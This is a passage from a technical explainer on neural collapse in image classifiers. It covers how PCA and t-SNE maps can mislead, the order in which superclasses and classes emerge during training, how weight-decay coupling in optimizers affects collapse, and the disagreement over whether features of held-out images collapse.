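
Principal component analysis (PCA) projects the features onto the two perpendicular directions with the most variance. This linear projection can shorten distances but never lengthen them. Groups that are far apart in a PCA plot are therefore also far apart in the full feature space, but groups that overlap may be separate in other directions. This limitation becomes serious late in training. Ten fully collapsed classes have equal variance in nine directions, so the first two components are arbitrary and show only 22% of the variance, and perfectly separated classes can overlap in the plot.

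The method t-SNE (t-distributed stochastic neighbour embedding) tries to preserve neighbourhoods. It converts distances from image i into probabilities,

p(j|i) = exp(−dᵢⱼ²/2σᵢ²) / Σₖ exp(−dᵢₖ²/2σᵢ²),

where dᵢⱼ is the distance between images i and j, and the sum covers all images except i. After averaging the two directions for each pair, it moves points around a plane until a similar set of probabilities, calculated from their distances there, matches as closely as possible. Separating true neighbours costs much more than placing distant images close together. A t-SNE map therefore preserves neighbours fairly well, while the gaps between groups and the sizes of groups mean little.

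t-SNE adjusts σᵢ for each image so that every image has roughly the same effective number of neighbours, called the perplexity. σᵢ is small in a tight class and large in a loose one, so both classes can fill similar areas of the map. A t-SNE map is therefore a poor way to look for neural collapse, because every class could shrink to a tenth of its width between two checkpoints with hardly any visible change.

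UMAP (uniform manifold approximation and projection) links each image to a fixed number of nearest neighbours, then arranges the points by pulling linked ones together and pushing others apart. It also rescales distances around each image, so it has the same limitation. Another setting controls how close together points can be, so the user partly decides how compact the clusters look.

### How the settings change the map

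A low perplexity can split one class into several islands, because each image is linked to only a few neighbours. If the perplexity exceeds the number of images in a class, each image's neighbours must include images of other classes, and real groups can merge. With 1,000 images per class, comparing maps at perplexities of 10, 30 and 100 would show which islands depend on the perplexity.

Both methods can produce different arrangements depending on the random seed. Two runs of t-SNE on identical features may show the same clusters but put the cats beside the dogs in one map and beside the trucks in the other. Starting from the first two principal components, rather than at random, makes the broad layout more repeatable and usually closer to the layout in the original feature space. Comparing the distances between class means in that space shows whether cats are closer to dogs than to trucks.

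When t-SNE maps are fitted separately at each epoch, differences between them do not reliably show how the features changed. Rotating or reflecting a map does not change how well it fits, and each new fit can also rearrange the clusters. If the frog images move from the left of the map to the right between epochs 10 and 11, their features may hardly have changed. Using the same seed does not solve this, because small differences in the features can lead to a different arrangement.

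Several methods reduce the problem, but each has a drawback. Starting each map from the previous one keeps the clusters in place, but an outdated layout can persist. Fitting all epochs together gives them a common map, but if the features rotate, every point moves even when the relations between classes stay the same. PCA with one fixed pair of axes is the easiest to interpret. Axes from the last checkpoint show when the final arrangement appeared, but hide any early structure in other directions.

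### How t-SNE can exaggerate clusters

A map can also show clear clusters where the features have almost none. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma proved in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* (2025) that a t-SNE map does not reliably show how strongly the data are clustered.

This is because adding the same constant c to every squared distance multiplies the numerator and every term of the denominator in the formula for p(j|i) by exp(−c/2σᵢ²). The factors cancel, so the probabilities, the perplexity and the best map all stay the same. Real points can have these new distances, since adding a separate feature for each image, equal to √(c/2) for that image and 0 for all others, increases the squared distance between any two images by exactly c.

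Suppose there are two large classes, with a squared distance of 1 between images of the same class and 100 between images of different classes. Now add 10,000 to all of them:

| | Original features | After adding 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Distance within a class | 1 | 100.0 |
| Distance between classes | 10 | 100.5 |
| Silhouette | 0.90 | 0.005 |
| Trace ratio (within-class / between-class) | 0.02 | 202 |
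| Best t-SNE map | Two separate islands | The same map |

The islands are partly real, because an image's nearest neighbours still belong to its own class, but the map exaggerates the gap between them. The exact construction needs as many extra dimensions as images. Within-class spread over hundreds of unrelated directions has a similar effect, because it adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and early checkpoints could plausibly have features like that. The theorem is about t-SNE and may not apply to UMAP, but UMAP's rescaling of distances is a reason for similar caution.

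A map is still a quick way to find mislabelled images, unexpected subgroups or a class that has split in two, but such findings should be reported only after a measurement on all 512 features confirms them. For an island containing one class, the silhouette and the trace ratio measure how separate and how tight it is. If a class appears to split, the split can be checked by clustering the class's features without using the map and calculating the adjusted Rand index between those clusters and the islands. It is best to repeat the measurement on images that were not in the map, because a group picked out by eye tends to look distinct on the images used to find it.

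## The order in which class structure appears and the training choices that change it

In a typical training run, broad groups of classes separate first, then individual classes, and collapse happens last, if it happens at all. The order of the first two stages is the same for many networks and training recipes. Collapse depends on settings that are easy to overlook, such as how the optimizer applies weight decay.

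| Stage | When | Typical measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights | Step 0 | A linear probe beats guessing, but clustering finds little |
| Broad groups | First few epochs | Most errors stay within a superclass, such as a cat labelled "dog" |
| Separate classes | Until the network fits nearly all its training images | Class accuracy, the neighbour-label share and the adjusted Rand index rise |
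| Collapse | Well after that, in some runs | On training images, NC1, NC2 and NC3 fall, and related classes stop being closer than unrelated ones |

The stages occur over the course of training, and they overlap. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* found a similar coarse-to-fine order, but from layer to layer in trained networks.

### Superclasses before classes on ImageNet

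The most detailed evidence for the early order comes from Malashin and colleagues, who used ImageNet. Its 1,000 classes belong to WordNet, a database that arranges word meanings from general terms, called hypernyms, to more specific ones. For example, "dog" is a hypernym of "bulldog". The researchers used WordNet to group the classes into three superclasses: artifacts (522 classes), animals (398) and everything else (80).

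The researchers trained the networks only on the 1,000 class labels and measured superclass accuracy by looking up the superclass of each predicted class. A network that labels a bulldog "spitz" gets the class wrong but the superclass right. This needs only the saved predictions and no extra training.

Superclass accuracy is always at least as high as class accuracy, because a wrong answer can still fall in the right group. The researchers therefore also divided the classes at random into three groups of the same sizes. If a is the class accuracy and B is the chance that two random images share a group, the accuracy for random groups is about

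a + (1 − a)B.

For these group sizes, B = 0.522² + 0.398² + 0.08² = 0.437. Subtracting B from the accuracy leaves a(1 − B), which is proportional to a, so random groups improve at the same pace as the classes. If the WordNet superclasses improve faster, it must be because of which classes they contain.

Malashin and colleagues divided each accuracy by its highest value during training and called the result relative accuracy. They then counted the epochs that a ResNet-50 needed to reach 95%, in a run of 200 epochs:

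| Images and number of groups | WordNet groups | Random groups |
|---|---|---|
| All images, 3 groups | 6 | 64 |
| All images, 72 groups | 31 | 114 |
| Animals only, 2 groups | 6 | 46 |
| Animals only, 7 groups | 20 | 109 |
| Animals only, 18 groups | 48 | 114 |

Finer WordNet groups took longer to learn, but always much less time than random groups. ResNet-18, MobileNet-V3 (a small convolutional network) and a vision transformer also learned the superclasses early. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 both needed 31 epochs to learn the 72 WordNet groups, but ResNet-18 learned the random groups faster, in 88 epochs, so the larger network was slower only on the finer distinctions.

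The figure of six epochs makes superclass learning look more complete than it was. Final accuracy on the three superclasses was 97.7%, and 95% of that is 92.8%, so the error at epoch 6 was still about 7.2%, three times its final value of 2.3%. By the same calculation, the error for the random groups at epoch 64 was only 1.4 times its final value. The paper's plot of errors shows a similar pattern. For the first 10 to 20 epochs, superclass errors were further above their final level than class errors were, and after that the curves were similar. The network made most of its progress on the superclasses early, but it kept improving on them until the end of training, as it learned the classes.

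The same order appears in a confusion matrix, which counts how often a network mistakes each class for each other class. Malashin and colleagues placed related classes side by side and saw blocks along the diagonal in the first epochs, meaning that most errors were between related classes. The blocks had gaps, so WordNet only partly matched the network's confusions. *Do Convolutional Neural Networks Learn Class Hierarchy?* (2017) had earlier compared the matrices of AlexNet, an older convolutional network, after its first, second and final epochs. It also found that responses settled later in deeper layers than in shallow ones.

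### Smaller datasets

CIFAR-100 has 20 superclasses of five classes each. Malashin and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on it to 77% accuracy and again found that superclasses came first, but their lead over random groups was smaller than on ImageNet. They suggest this is because the superclasses are small and some are hard to tell apart. For example, buses and trains are in "vehicles 1", but streetcars are in "vehicles 2".

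*Tree-Structured Orthonormal Decomposition of the Aitchison Simplex* (2026) splits the gradient of a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-100 into a part that separates superclasses and a part that separates classes within them. The within-superclass share rose from 0.68 to 0.74 over 200 epochs. This fits a network learning superclasses before the classes within them, because the gradient is largest where predictions are still wrong, but the change is small.

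If networks learn broad groups without help, building these groups into training should help mainly at the start. *Integrating domain knowledge* (2018) tested this with a class hierarchy. On CIFAR-100, accuracy rose much faster at first with the hierarchy, but the advantage almost vanished after the first half of training. Final accuracy was 54.6% with the hierarchy and 55.4% without it. On a dataset of 555 kinds of bird, however, final accuracy was 61.9% with the hierarchy and 56.5% without it, so an ordinary classifier does not always catch up within the same number of steps.

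For CIFAR-10, the natural test is to separate the six animal classes from the four vehicle classes. Ten classes can be divided into groups of six and four in only 210 ways, so it is easy to compute the accuracy for every division. In each division, 21 of the 45 pairs of classes fall in the same group. A network with 55% class accuracy, a typical figure after one epoch, would therefore average 0.55 + 0.45 × 21/45, or 76%, over all 210 divisions. An animal–vehicle accuracy of 80% at that point would be only four points above this baseline.

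### Feature distances and WordNet distances

Superclass accuracy depends on the classifier head as well as the features. To study the features directly, Malashin and colleagues compared two distances for every pair of classes. One was the number of steps between the classes in WordNet. The other came from the features:

1. For each image of one class, find its nearest neighbour among a sample of images from the other class.
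2. Calculate the share of these nearest-neighbour distances that are below a radius r.
3. Average this share over all radii up to a maximum, and subtract the result from 1.

The correlation between WordNet distance and feature distance rose rapidly in the first five epochs, peaked at about 0.6 in the upper layers around the middle of training, and then declined. At the peak, WordNet distance accounted for roughly 36% of the variance in feature distance (0.6 squared), so the class structure in the features differed substantially from WordNet's.

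They measured these distances in a ten-dimensional UMAP embedding because ordinary distances between the original features did not show the classes separating as expected. UMAP rescales distances, so the exact peak is hard to interpret. Repeating the calculation with distances between class means in the original feature space would be a useful check.

Neural collapse predicts the late decline in the correlation, because the class means in a simplex are all equally far apart. The decline can be slow because a correlation depends on the pattern of the distances, not on how much they differ. Suppose the WordNet distances for cat–dog, cat–truck and dog–truck are 4, 14 and 14. Feature distances of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.9 correlate perfectly with them, and so do 0.89, 0.90 and 0.90, even though the second set of distances is nearly equal, as in a simplex. It is therefore best to plot the spread of the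 distances as well as the correlation.

UMAP plots of a ResNet-152 are consistent with this. Malashin and colleagues trained the network for 350 epochs in the setting that Papyan and colleagues used to study neural collapse. In plots of individual images, the relations between classes seemed to have disappeared by the end of training. Plots of the class centres alone still showed the hierarchy at the final epoch, though it had faded. Averaging removes much of the noise from individual images, which would explain why small differences were visible only between the centres.

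### Does superclass collapse come before class collapse?

Malashin and colleagues also measured neural collapse for the three superclasses. For each superclass, they averaged the means of its classes and the head's weight vectors for those classes. NC1, NC3 and NC4 approached their collapsed values earlier for the superclasses than for the 1,000 classes, but the superclass means did not approach a simplex.

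The timing of changes in these measures is more informative than their final values. Suppose that the ten classes of CIFAR-10 have collapsed onto a perfect simplex. All six animal means then have the same position along the line from the average vehicle to the average animal. The pseudoinverse version of NC1, which Malashin and colleagues used, only measures variation along that line, so it is zero for the division into animals and vehicles, but also for any random division into six and four classes. The trace ratio is 8 for every such division, because the six animal classes remain far apart in other directions. A low superclass NC1 at the end of training may therefore be only a side effect of class collapse, whereas an early fall is evidence that the superclasses separated first.

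NC4 leads early partly because of the number of labels. The classifier's head and the nearest class mean agree by chance more often with three labels than with 1,000.

The lack of a simplex among the superclass means is also unsurprising, because superclasses of such different sizes could not form one at the same time as the classes. If all 1,000 class means formed a simplex, the mean of the 80-class group would lie about 3.5 times as far from the overall mean as that of the 522-class group, since averaging more vectors cancels more of their length.

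### Animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10

Pandolfo and colleagues trained a small network with four convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing). To look for broad groups in held-out images, they used t-SNE at three checkpoints to place each layer's features along a single line. The trained networks formed clusters for single classes and also larger groups, which were animals and vehicles on CIFAR-10 and footwear and other clothing on Fashion-MNIST. The layers of the classifier head reordered the clusters but added no further grouping.

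A t-SNE map is weak evidence about the gap between two groups, but the order of the clusters is informative. If ten clusters lay along a line in random order, the six animals and four vehicles would form two unbroken blocks only about 1% of the time. The study cannot establish which level came first, because it has only three checkpoints and measures neither level. Its results are consistent with the order on ImageNet but are not a separate test of it.

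The researchers then trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and tries to reconstruct it. Its compressing half had the same convolutional design as the classifier. On CIFAR-10, its features did not form clear groups by class. On digits and clothing, they formed weak groups, probably because images of the same digit or garment already look alike. The clusters therefore depended on the training task and not on the convolutional design alone.

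### Meaning or shared visual features

WordNet groups classes by meaning, but classes in the same group also tend to look alike. Most animals have eyes, and many have fur and legs. Class structure that correlates with WordNet could therefore reflect either meaning or appearance. Random superclasses do not help separate the two, because a random division breaks up both kinds of similarity.

The images' appearance is the better explanation, because these classifiers start from random weights and their labels do not indicate which classes are related. Malashin and colleagues suggest that related classes share features, so the units that detect those features respond to more images and train faster. This agrees with linear-network theory, in which a network learns the strongest patterns in the data first.

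They also tested two other explanations for why superclasses might come first, and the results supported neither. The first was that early layers, which often settle before late ones, are enough to recognize superclasses. In linear probes at several checkpoints, however, the later layers were better for both superclasses and classes, and no intermediate layer matched them. The second was that superclasses depend on coarse, blurry image content, which a network might learn before fine detail. But superclass accuracy was no less dependent on fine detail early in training.

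The order is also similar from one network to another. *Let's Agree to Agree* (2019) trained 100 copies of a small network on five classes of small mammals and recorded the most common prediction for each image. The classes appeared one at a time, in an order that the networks shared. Since the copies started from different random weights, the order probably comes from the data.

Broad groups can form without labels. *HEX* (2024) studied self-supervised training, in which a network learns, for example, to give two altered copies of the same photograph similar features. A nearest-neighbour classifier on these features became more accurate for both superclasses and classes as training continued. The autoencoder, also trained without labels, formed no clear groups on CIFAR-10. One difference is that an autoencoder has to preserve the colour and position of everything in the picture, while the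 self-supervised task favours features that ignore such details.

Experiments with merged labels suggest that visual differences also affect class structure. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, a network trained on natural superclasses separated only those subclasses in its features that were sufficiently different.

"Shared visual features" can include backgrounds. Animals are often photographed on grass and artifacts indoors, so an early split between them could reflect the backgrounds as much as the objects themselves. CIFAR-100 offers a simple test of whether early groups follow appearance or category, because its streetcars look like buses and trains but share a superclass with lawn-mowers and rockets. If a network early in training confuses streetcars with buses more than with lawn-mowers, its early groups follow appearance.

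### How the optimizer changes collapse

Training choices affect collapse more than they affect the early order in which class structure appears. Zhao and colleagues trained ResNet-9 and VGG-9 networks on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 with six optimizers. For each combination, they tried three learning rates, six values of momentum (how much of the previous step carries over into the next) and six strengths of weight decay. About 2,500 of the 3,888 runs, each 200 epochs long, reached 99% training accuracy.

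The optimizers differ in how they apply weight decay. In coupled weight decay, the optimizer adds λw to the gradient of each weight w before computing the step. In decoupled weight decay, it computes the step from the loss gradient alone and shrinks the weight separately. The two are identical for SGD without momentum but differ for Adam, which divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size and so also rescales the decay in the coupled version. AdamW is Adam with decoupled decay. Signum averages each gradient over recent steps and uses only the sign of the average. SGDW and SignumW are the decoupled versions of SGD and Signum.

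For a ResNet-9 on Fashion-MNIST, the final values in one comparison were:

| Optimizer | Weight decay | NC0 | NC1 | NC2 | NC3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | Coupled | 0.0002 | 0.05 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| SGDW | Decoupled | 0.55 | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.80 |
| Adam | Coupled | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| AdamW | Decoupled | 5.33 | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.78 |
| Signum | Coupled | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| SignumW | Decoupled | 3,186 | 0.30 | 1.15 | 1.40 |

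NC0 is the length of the sum of the head's weight vectors, divided by the number of features, and it must reach zero in a collapsed network. All six networks fitted almost all their training images, but the three with coupled weight decay came closer to collapse on every measure than their decoupled counterparts.

To isolate the effect of coupling, Zhao and colleagues trained a ResNet-9 on MNIST with a mixture of coupled and decoupled weight decay. They kept the total strength at 0.0005 and gradually moved it from decoupled to coupled. NC0, NC2 and NC3 improved smoothly, while validation accuracy hardly changed. The same numerical strength doesn't have the same effect in both forms, since Adam rescales only the coupled part, but the difference between Adam and AdamW remained when the researchers gave AdamW far stronger decay.

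Some decay seems necessary for collapse in practice. Without any, SGD runs on Fashion-MNIST fitted the training set by epoch 40, but after 2,000 epochs the lowest NC1 was still about 0.2 and the lowest NC3 about 0.7. With decay, the lowest values after 200 epochs were about 0.02 and 0.13. Momentum also affected collapse. Two runs with momentum of 0.7 and 0.9 reached almost the same training loss but had clearly different NC values, so training loss alone doesn't reliably show how far collapse has progressed.

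AdamW can tighten the features of each class when weight decay is high. With a weight decay of 5, 10,000 times the value in the mixing experiment, it reached an NC1 of 0.01 and an NC2 of 0.14, as low as any optimizer in that comparison. The images of each class had gathered tightly, and the class means were well spread. However, NC3 stayed at 0.49, which means the head had not aligned with the class means, and NC0 rose to 8.09.

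The results for larger networks are more limited. A ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet showed the same difference between Adam and AdamW. In small vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 with either optimizer, NC0 rose and then fell as weight decay increased, while NC3 fell and then rose. The rule for adaptive optimizers is therefore much less certain for transformers.

### Why decoupled decay can keep NC0 above zero

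Let s be the sum of the head's weight vectors. The cross-entropy gradient does not change s, so under SGD with decoupled decay only the decay does:

s(t+1) = (1 − ηλ) s(t),

where η is the learning rate and λ the strength of the decay. The sum shrinks exponentially. With coupled decay and momentum β, Zhao and colleagues obtain

s(t+1) = (1 + β − ηλ) s(t) − β s(t−1).

For small ηλ, the sum shrinks by a fraction of about ηλ/(1 − β) per step. A momentum of 0.9 therefore makes it shrink ten times as fast as it would without momentum, but only with coupled decay. This could explain much of the difference in NC0 between SGD and SGDW in the table.

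Adam is harder to analyse, so the proof uses sign descent, a simplified version of Adam that moves every weight by the same amount and takes only the direction from the gradient. The proof also assumes that the features already form a simplex and that only the head is trained.

Consider one feature and ten classes. Ordinary gradient descent might raise the weight for one class by 0.9 units and lower the other nine by 0.1 each, so the sum stays the same. Sign descent raises the first weight by 1 unit and lowers each of the other nine by 1, so the sum falls by 8. The same thing happens at every step. Decoupled decay pulls the sum back towards zero with a force proportional to its size, and the two effects balance when the sum for each feature has size

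(C − 2)/λ,

where C is the number of classes. For ten classes the limit is 1.6 with λ = 5 and 16,000 with λ = 0.0005, though a real run would end long before reaching 16,000. Stronger decay lowers the limit but never brings it to zero. With two classes the limit is zero, because one weight rises exactly as much as the other falls.

With coupled decay, the optimizer takes the sign of the loss gradient plus λw. As the network fits the labels, the loss gradient shrinks and the weights grow, until λw is the larger term and the steps reverse. NC0 then rises at first and falls later. Zhao and colleagues prove that it can reach zero if the learning rate decreases in a suitable way. (A summary table in the paper appears to list the two sign-descent results the wrong way round; the theorems and proofs support the version given here.)

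The proof shows why the head can fail to align even when the features are perfect. It doesn't cover how the features reach a simplex or whether AdamW makes that harder. The evidence on those questions comes only from the experiments.

### Feature length as a marker of collapse

Rupa asked when collapse happens within a run, and found that it coincides with a particular average feature length. Each network trained with cross-entropy for 200 epochs and then with squared error. For most networks, collapse meant a trace ratio below 0.01. The average feature length at that point depended on both the network and the dataset:

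| Network | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, five hidden layers | 1.05 | 1.37 | 0.90 |
| ResNet-20 | 5.87 | 1.68 | 1.52 |

The values for the fully connected network on Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10 use a looser threshold of 0.05. On Fashion-MNIST the length kept falling past that threshold, to 1.17 at a ratio of 0.012, so the "critical" length partly depends on the chosen threshold.

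Width, depth and weight decay mainly affected how long collapse took. On MNIST, widening the fully connected network from 128 to 1,024 units brought collapse forward from epoch 383 to epoch 257, but the feature length at collapse fell by only 13%. Raising weight decay from 0.00001 to 0.00005 moved collapse from epoch 380 to epoch 290, but at 0.0005 none of the three runs collapsed, and NC1 stalled near 0.03.

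To test whether reaching the right feature length causes collapse, Rupa changed the length directly. In one set of networks, the average length was about 16 after the cross-entropy phase, and multiplying the weights of the last hidden layer by 0.3 or 3 changed it to about 5 or 49. After training resumed with squared error, all nine networks collapsed at an average length between 1.05 and 1.10. The shortened features briefly fell below this range, then grew back to it. The time to collapse did not differ significantly, even though some networks had started much closer to the final length.

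Length is therefore a sign of collapse, not its cause. It is also a poor early warning. In 12 runs, length crossed the critical value an average of 75 epochs before NC1 met the threshold, but the standard deviation was 51 epochs. Rupa also found that length gave no earlier warning than other signals, such as the training loss.

A simple calculation explains why squared error leads to a stable length. Its target is a score of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, so scores that are too large increase the loss. If the features and the head form matching simplexes with equal weight decay, Rupa finds that the best feature length is

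√( ((C − 1)/C) (1 − λ/2) ).

For ten classes and small λ, the formula gives about 0.95, close to the 1.05 that the fully connected network reached on MNIST. The formula has no terms for the network or the images, so it cannot explain the 5.87 for ResNet-20.

Cross-entropy has no such target, since larger correct scores always lower the loss. In the 600-epoch run that used cross-entropy alone and never met the collapse criterion, the average length stayed between 11 and 25. Applying the lengths in the table to an ordinary cross-entropy run would be risky, even if that run does collapse. The evidence is also limited to small networks, at most ten classes and mostly three seeds per setting. An attempt with CIFAR-100 failed when the switch to squared error destabilized the network.

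### Augmentation, batch normalization and learning-rate cuts

Data augmentation can prevent neural collapse by making the training set harder to fit. Malashin and colleagues trained their ResNet-152 with and without random horizontal flips. The version with flips did not reach 100% training accuracy, and they saw no neural collapse in it. Flips are among the mildest forms of augmentation, so a network trained with a standard recipe of crops and colour changes may never reach the last stage. But this is one comparison on a dataset with 1,000 classes, and a network could fit flipped images of ten classes more easily.

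Batch normalization seems to improve clustering, but its effect on when clusters form is unknown. In *Impact of Batch Normalization on Convolutional Network Representations*, Potgieter, Mouton and Davel (2025) trained a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10 and a smaller network on MNIST, each with and without batch normalization, using four seeds. Networks with batch normalization tended to form better clusters on the training images. On CIFAR-10 they also reached 86.0% test accuracy, against 79.4% without it, although both versions fitted nearly all the training images.

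The CIFAR-10 networks with batch normalization also used a learning rate ten times as high as those without it, so the comparison changed two things at once. The MNIST networks shared one learning rate, but Potgieter and colleagues stopped training them as soon as they fitted the training set, which is when the terminal phase begins. The study therefore provides little evidence about collapse.

Cutting the learning rate may let the classes tighten because the steps are smaller, but it also slows weight decay, which could hinder collapse. If a run cuts the learning rate tenfold after one third and again after two thirds of its epochs, as Zhao and colleagues did, about 90% of the total weight decay happens before the first cut, 9% between the cuts and 1% after the second.

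Rupa's ResNet-20 runs may show the first effect. The second learning-rate cut came at epoch 650, and on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, all three seeds first met the collapse criterion at epoch 660, the last recorded epoch. The cut may have triggered the final drop, but confirming this would require a run without it. To see both effects, one could save a checkpoint before each cut and continue training from it both with and without the cut.

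### Curves that look wrong

Many odd-looking curves have ordinary explanations. The table below lists likely causes, and its last column gives a quick way to check each one.

| Curve | Likely cause | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Values jump around at the first few checkpoints | Batch-normalization averages are still unreliable | Recompute the averages for each checkpoint |
| WordNet superclasses improve no faster than random groups | The superclasses do not look alike, or the first checkpoint is too late | Look at the confusion matrix and add checkpoints within the first epoch |
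| Correlation with WordNet rises, then falls | Normal if the classes are collapsing | See whether the distances between class means are becoming equal |
| Training accuracy levels off below 100% and NC1 stays high | Augmentation, wrong labels or a network that is too small | Measure accuracy on unaltered training images, then train once without augmentation |
| Training accuracy is 100% but NC1 stays near 0.1 or above | Too little weight decay, or too few epochs of cross-entropy | Train for longer and try stronger decay |
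| NC1 stalls near 0.03 with strong weight decay | Too much decay | Reduce it two- to fivefold |
| NC1 falls but NC3 stays high and NC0 grows | Decoupled decay in an adaptive optimizer such as AdamW | Repeat the run with Adam or SGD |
| All the curves go flat just after a learning-rate cut | Weight decay has become much slower | Continue a copy from before the cut at the old rate |
| NC1 or feature length jumps at one epoch | A change of loss function or learning rate | Compare the epoch with the training schedule |
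| Feature length falls to zero | The network has shrunk its features to nothing, as in Rupa's fully connected networks under SGD with a learning rate of 0.1 | Check accuracy and lower the learning rate |
| Feature length is almost the same at every checkpoint and in every run | A normalization layer just before the head fixes it, as in many transformers | Measure the length before that layer |
| NC1 falls for training images but not for held-out ones | Normal in the terminal phase | Plot both curves and report them separately |

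## Testing whether clusters come from the images or from the labels

Features can collapse even when the labels are random, so a tight cluster of training images may mean only that the network fitted the labels. To find out what the images contribute, researchers need control experiments that change or remove the labels, or that use images the network has not trained on.

### Random labels

The simplest control is to give every training image a random label and train the same network again. The images within each new class have no shared content, so any grouping by class must come from the labels.

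Zhu and colleagues ran this experiment on CIFAR-10 with five versions of ResNet-18, which had 4, 8, 16, 32 or the usual 64 channels in the first stage. The narrowest has about 45,000 parameters, fewer than the number of training images. Wider networks misclassified fewer training images, and their features came closer to collapse. With enough width, the network memorized all the random labels and formed one tight group of features for each class. Fully connected networks between 8 and 2,048 units wide showed the same pattern, and replacing the photographs with random pixels gave similar results.

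Held-out images cannot group by random labels, because the images contain no information about those labels. If 10,000 test images are randomly labeled, with 1,000 per class, the class means differ only by chance. The earlier formula for small samples then gives a trace ratio of 999/0.9, or about 1,110, while the ratio for the same network's training images could be below 0.01. These figures follow from the design of the control. Zhu and colleagues plotted only training images in their random-label experiment.

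Measuring the features of held-out images against the images' true labels would be more informative. If those features separate frogs from trucks better than an untrained network's features do, the network has learned something about the images even though its training labels were useless.

A random-label run also provides a baseline for how quickly features collapse. If they collapse much sooner with real labels than with random ones, the resemblance between images of the same class probably helped. For a fair test, both runs need the same network, optimizer and learning-rate schedule.

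Even with correct labels, collapse on the training set is weak evidence that a network will classify new images well. Zhu and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with three optimizers. The features collapsed with all three, but test accuracy differed noticeably. Many different networks can compute the same features for the training images but quite different features for other images.

### The dispute over held-out collapse

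The label of a held-out frog photograph plays no part in training. If the photograph's features are close to those of other frog photographs, the network must be using something in the pixels. Researchers disagree about whether the features of held-out images only group by class or actually collapse toward a single point for each class.

Hui and colleagues argue that the features of new images do not collapse, and they distinguish strong from weak test collapse. In strong test collapse, the features of every new image converge to the point for its correct class. In weak test collapse, they converge to one of C points, where C is the number of classes, but that point may belong to the wrong class. Both definitions fix the size of the training set and let the number of training steps grow without limit.

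Strong test collapse is practically impossible, because it would have to occur even in a network trained on ten images. That network's features would then determine the best possible label for any new image. Weak test collapse is possible but does not guarantee accuracy. Hui and colleagues point out that extra layers could replace an image's features with a code for the predicted class. The features of all test images would then lie on exactly ten points, but the network would make the same errors.

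Their example also exposes a difficulty with measuring held-out collapse. Suppose that all test images lie on ten equally spaced points, one per predicted class, and that errors are spread evenly over the wrong classes. The trace ratio, calculated with the correct labels, depends on accuracy:

| Test accuracy | Trace ratio with correct labels |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.27 |
| 95% | 0.12 |
| 99% | 0.02 |

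With the predicted labels, the ratio would be zero in all three rows. A high held-out ratio can therefore come from misclassified images as well as loose clusters, and calculating it with both sets of labels helps to distinguish the two causes. Hui and colleagues used k-means centres instead of class means to measure weak collapse.

Neither weak nor strong test collapse occurred in their ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, though the weak measure was lower. They also trained several architectures on five datasets until the training loss was close to zero. The test images always kept much more variation than the training images. Training variation was sometimes not negligible either, as in VGG networks on CIFAR-10.

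In a further experiment, Hui and colleagues varied the number of CIFAR-10 training images from 12,500 to 50,000 and stopped each run when the training loss reached 0.000001. Larger training sets left more variation among the training images but less among the test images. They expect that with unlimited training, the variation among the training images would reach zero for every training set size.

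Galanti, György and Hutter (2021), in *On the Role of Neural Collapse in Transfer Learning*, reached the opposite conclusion, that collapse extends to new images and even to new classes. They measured the class-distance normalized variance, or CDNV. For two classes with mean features μ₁ and μ₂ it is

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

where Var is the mean squared distance from an image's features to its class mean. They averaged V over all pairs of classes.

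If ten class means form a simplex and the classes have equal spread, the CDNV is 0.45 times the trace ratio, so the two numbers are not interchangeable. The CDNV is also more sensitive to one pair of close classes. In the earlier artificial dataset of trucks and overlapping cats and dogs, the trace ratio is 0.026, but the average CDNV is 0.115, almost all of it from the cat-dog pair.

Galanti and colleagues trained convolutional networks on between 5 and 60 classes, using three collections of photographs and one of handwritten characters. During training, the CDNV fell for both the training images and new images of the same classes. Networks trained on more classes had a lower CDNV on unseen classes, but tended to have a higher CDNV on their training classes. On unseen classes, the CDNV remained relatively large for all three photograph collections.

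Their theory explains why more data should help. Up to a small chance of failure, the CDNV for new images of two known classes is at most

(V_train + B)(1 + A)²,

where V_train is the CDNV on the training images. A and B typically shrink in proportion to 1/√m, where m is the number of training images per class, provided that the class means stay well apart. Ten times as many images would make them about three times smaller. The guarantee approaches the training value only as m grows without limit.

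Hui and colleagues object that a result counts as collapse only if the variation vanishes for a training set of fixed size. Suppose a network's held-out CDNV falls from 2 to 0.3 and then levels off. Galanti and colleagues would describe this as collapse carrying over, at least partly, to new images, while Hui and colleagues would describe the same result as a failure to collapse.

The choice of measure also causes confusion. *Generalization Bounds for Few-Shot Transfer Learning with Pretrained Classifiers* (2022), a follow-up by Galanti and colleagues, notes that variability collapse originally required only that the average within-class variance approach zero. The CDNV and the trace ratio can also fall because classes move apart. The follow-up treats high nearest-class-mean accuracy as a weaker form of collapse. Held-out images can reach it while still varying widely within each class.

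Features can evidently be useful long before they collapse, despite the remaining variation. Galanti and colleagues proved that the expected error of a nearest-mean classifier on k classes is at most 16(k − 1)V(1 + 1/n), where n is the number of labelled images per class. With five classes and five images each, the bound is 76.8V. Random guessing is wrong 80% of the time, so the bound guarantees better accuracy than guessing only if V is below about 0.01. On Mini-ImageNet, a small set of ImageNet photographs, a linear classifier trained on 25 images from five new classes was 72% to 75% accurate.

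When testing whether clusters come from the images or from the labels, which images share a label matters more than what the label is called. Held-out images cluster by class because of their content. Training images cluster more tightly, and much of that difference comes from the network fitting those particular images.

### Merging and splitting the labels

In ordinary training, the labels match the visible categories, so their effects are hard to separate. Hong and Ling (2024) note in *Beyond Unconstrained Features* that the unconstrained-features model does not fully explain how the dataset and the network's architecture affect collapse. Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) studied the dataset's effect in *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?* by making the labels disagree with the visible categories.

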